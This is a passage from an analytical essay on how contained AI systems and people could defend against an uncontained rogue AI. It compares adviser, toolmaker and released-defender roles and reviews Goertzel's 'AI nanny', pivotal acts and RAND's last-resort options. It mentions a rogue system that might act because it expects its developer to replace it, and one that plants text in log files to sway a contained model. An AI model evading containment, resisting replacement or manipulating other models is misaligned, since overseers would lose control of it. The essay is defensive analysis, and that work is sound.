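- **Denial:** keeping it away from chips, money and accounts.
- **Shutdown:** stopping every copy.
- **Damage limitation:** keeping hospitals, power grids and other services working while it is still active.

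Defenders may not need to succeed at all five. A system that can't get chips will struggle to improve, and one that can't do much harm is less urgent to find. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues for stopping systems at the point where they try to do harm. Unlike containment at a laboratory, this approach would, if it worked, also protect against people who misuse AI, including openly released models.

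Detection includes working out who is responsible for an attack. In one of the *Infinite Potential* exercises run by RAND, an American research institute, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that wrongly blamed a rival for the attack could start a war.

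A contained system could take part as an adviser or as a toolmaker. A developer could also release it to act as a defender.

| Role | What leaves the container | Who acts | Is the system still contained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Proposals, such as a list of software flaws | People, who decide what to carry out | Yes |
| Toolmaker | Narrow programs that people inspect first | People, using the tools | The maker is, but the tools are not |
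| Released defender | The system's own actions | The system | No |

The toolmaker role is safe only if the tools are simple enough for people to understand. A program that recognises one kind of attack might be simple enough, but one that rewrites itself as it spreads would not be. If a released defender won, that wouldn't show that a contained system could have done the same.

### The defender's advantages

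The case for the contained side has four premises.

1. *The defender has more compute.* An outside system might have only a ten-thousandth of a large developer's compute. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, makes a similar point. A rogue system might have to scrounge for machines and fight their defences, while a defender could use whole data centres. The objection is that one good attack may not need many researchers. Extra compute helps most with work that divides easily, such as searching millions of files for flaws.
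2. *People will cooperate with it.* Companies can hand over their code and records, cloud providers can close accounts, and police can seize machines. But cooperation is slow, especially across borders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, another forum post, adds that people who control a defensive AI are legally liable for it, so it couldn't operate outside the law. This matters most when a machine's owner refuses to help or can't be found. Most owners would be glad to get rid of an intruder.
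3. *The defender starts ahead.* AI companies have stronger models in-house than anyone can download. They would have no such lead over a stolen copy of their best model, or over a system hidden on their own computers. The defenders would then have to rely on their other advantages.
4. *There is time to prepare.* Defenders can repair software and practise shutdowns before an attack. They might prepare for the wrong one, but the first attackers may also be weak. The same forum post argues that a system expecting its developer to replace it might act even with poor odds of success. A failed attempt would give a useful warning, provided that people noticed it and responded.

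### The cost of a two-week review

Suppose the contained and uncontained systems improve equally fast, but people spend two weeks reviewing everything the contained one produces. Counting two weeks as half a month, and using the 4.5-month doubling time for software quality, the uncontained system improves during the review by a factor of

2^(0.5/4.5) ≈ 1.08

If software quality doubles ten times as fast, the factor is

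2^(0.5/0.45) ≈ 2.2

The defenders are therefore acting on work that is behind by a factor of about 1.08 at the normal pace and 2.2 at the fast one. Even the larger factor is small compared with their 10,000-fold advantage in compute. If doubling software quality is worth as much as doubling compute, cancelling that advantage would take about 13.3 doublings, so at the fast pace the review would have to last six months.

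Reaction time is a bigger problem. If an attack takes one day, even a good response is useless if it arrives two weeks later. Reviewers can avoid some of the delay by approving tools and plans in advance, so that a simple program can react immediately. OpenAI already does something similar when its monitoring automatically halts a job after a model reaches the internet. The response to an attack that nobody planned for would still have to wait for people to approve it.

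The contained system's prospects are worse if only the uncontained one keeps improving. A company might stop upgrading its defender because it can't show that the next version would be safe. If the uncontained system's software quality doubled every 4.5 months, it would take five years to make up for a 10,000-fold disadvantage in compute. At the fast pace, it would take six months.

A system with so few chips probably couldn't improve at either pace, though a state running stolen weights in its own data centres might. An uncontained system could also switch to newly released open models without doing any research itself, so a company that froze its defender for a year could lose its lead.

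### Defending from inside a container

A contained system can't directly watch the networks it is meant to protect. People can bring it copies of code and activity records, but the copies go out of date, and the uncontained system may have written some of their contents. It could leave text in a log file to influence the contained system when it reads the file. If it were a stolen copy of the same model, it could test the messages on itself. Defenders would therefore have to screen what enters the container as well as what leaves it, which worsens the trade-off between containment and usefulness.

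Attackers have an advantage in breaking in, because they need only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything. But to keep running, an uncontained system also has to find more machines, pay for them or take them over, and avoid notice throughout. If it needs eight such steps and defenders have an independent 25% chance of catching it at each, it gets through all eight only about 10% of the time. Later chances to catch it don't help if the first step is enough to cause a disaster.

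Some defences also need physical work. Chan and colleagues compare viruses, which copy themselves and spread, with vaccines, which people have to manufacture, distribute and give to each recipient. AI could speed up the design of both and still leave the defenders behind. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more optimistic. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. This is a strong reply to scenarios in which AI rebuilds industry within a few years, but it is weaker against an attack that needs only a small laboratory, because the attack could come before anyone had built the defences.

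The most awkward problem is trust. Developers would be taking advice from a system that they contain because they don't trust it. How much this matters depends on whether they can check the advice:

- If the system reports a flaw in a program, testers can reproduce it.
- If it proposes a repair, they can test that too, though a repair may introduce a new flaw that the tests miss.
- If it recommends which networks to disconnect first in a crisis, nobody can find out whether it is right until the crisis comes.

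A contained system is therefore most useful for repair and least reliable for strategy. Even with repair, people can check that the flaws it reports are real, but not that it has reported every flaw it found.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of adviser in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. If it really had no goals, it would have no reason to manipulate its users, but someone would have to show that its training hadn't given it goals by accident. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high. A guardrail can only stop systems that people have placed behind it, so against an uncontained system, a Scientist AI would mainly be an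 adviser.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Cybersecurity offers some evidence about the adviser's role. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to help secure their software. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in some of the world's most important systems. The main limit on defence was then how quickly people could patch them.

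Whether better flaw-finding helps attackers or defenders depends partly on how good both sides already are. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't fixed it.

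| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 10.0 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the number of flaws attackers can use rises at first and then falls almost to zero, but if they fix only half, it keeps rising. So while patching is slow, better models could help attackers more than defenders, even if both sides have the same models. AI can both find flaws and write patches, but people still have to test the patches and install them on machines that can't easily be switched off.

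The same problem arose under time pressure in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. According to TechTarget, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

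The defenders did fairly well in those five days, partly by temporarily closing websites. This measure is crude, but it needs no AI and gives a website's owner time to install a fix.

Both cases are only an analogy for a contained system fighting an uncontained one. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which is different from isolating a model because its aims might be bad. The organisations could also check the flaws it reported. Neither case involved a known adversary that was improving itself and adapting to each repair. The evidence supports using AI to find weaknesses before an attack, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting who would win once an attack had started.

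### Letting the defender act by itself

If review is too slow, a developer may want to release its defender. Holden Karnofsky's *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022) calls this dilemma the deployment problem. A cautious developer could cause a catastrophe by using a powerful system too soon, but if it waits, someone less careful may use one first. Karnofsky favours deploying AI for defence once it is safe enough, but it is hard for the developer to decide when that is.

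*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a defender that would operate outside containment, somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely, then hand over control within 200 years. Its built-in goals would discourage it from changing those goals, quickly making itself more intelligent, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose.

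Goertzel's argument has five premises:

1. *Nobody can practically halt technological progress.* A pause that countries could verify would disprove this, but so far they lack the means to verify one.
2. *Smaller groups will become able to do greater damage.* Defences may improve as well, so this alone doesn't show that the world will become more dangerous.
3. *People will become less able to monitor and prevent the dangers.* They could use narrower AI tools for this without handing over control.
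4. *A nanny is much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while it improves itself without limit.* According to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.
5. *A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.* This is a value judgement, and some people would prefer a long ban to the risk of handing over control.

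The fourth premise is the weakest. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers could write down, and accepted that a nanny would be harder to build from a system whose workings they didn't understand well. Today's frontier models are much closer to that kind of system. The ban on rapid self-improvement could also let a rival overtake the nanny if the rival were already running and improving. Goertzel's argument that the nanny could prevent rivals covered only stopping people from building one, which he thought it could do because it would be smarter than they were.

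Yudkowsky argues that the first group to build a safe, powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics chips, which he doesn't recommend but uses to show how much power such an act would require. He believes no system weak enough to be safe could do anything on that scale.

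If he is right, advisers and toolmakers can't make the world permanently safe. But countering one uncontained system that is short of chips is much easier than permanently preventing every dangerous AI, and defenders could do it several times without ever achieving permanent prevention.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to the plan itself in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Critch argues that the case for pivotal acts assumes an AI company has to act alone, when it could show outsiders what its systems can do and win their support for regulation. A company that planned to shut down its competitors by force would also frighten them into racing harder. Critch does want humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has leaked onto the internet, but doesn't want AI companies planning to build them. A follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal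 processes*, argues that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many smaller acts.

One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts understand this option but are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan. The main disagreement is probably over whether those institutions can be persuaded. Events since then partly support each side, as AI incidents helped bring about pauses and public calls for a slowdown, but no government has yet limited the pace of AI research.

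Steven Byrnes is pessimistic even about defenders whose AI does what they want. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that these defenders will mostly keep their AI within laws and social norms, while an out-of-control system will ignore both. The objection applies to all three roles, but most strongly to a released defender, whose main advantage is that it can act without asking permission. Legal limits reduce that advantage, but without them the defender could become a second uncontained system.

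### Options of last resort

Vermeer examined what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. The study considered only measures that might work globally, on short notice and without other countries' agreement. Two of these measures use no AI.

| Option | How it would work | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics and power grids on the ground | Uncertain effect, enormous damage to people's own infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
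| Internet shutdown | Operators stop directing traffic, or disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables | The internet has many alternative routes, and people depend on it too |
| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power that the rogue system needs | The rogue system might defeat them, and people might not be able to remove them afterwards |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | An AI searches for the rogue system and removes it from infected machines | It may need so much freedom that people lose control of it |

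One nuclear explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Even then, a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, so computers in large data centres might survive. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

An internet shutdown would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubts that it would be complete. Most of the largest network providers are probably outside the United States. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's address directory are American, so the directory might be an easier target. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the directory. A shutdown would only contain the rogue system. People would still have to remove it from every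 machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI would be a released defender, so the same conflict between control and effectiveness would apply. Its larger supply of compute might make up for the restrictions that keep it under human control, if capability depends on compute. Digital vermin would have to modify themselves to compete, so even if a contained system designed them, people couldn't fully inspect what they would become.

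Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread everywhere. This follows partly from the study's narrow scope. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network, and notes that these would probably be better whenever people could identify specific targets. Local measures work best before a system has spread, and many need cooperation between countries and companies, so Vermeer recommends arranging that cooperation before a crisis. A contained adviser could help draft and test such plans, because people would still have time then to check its work.
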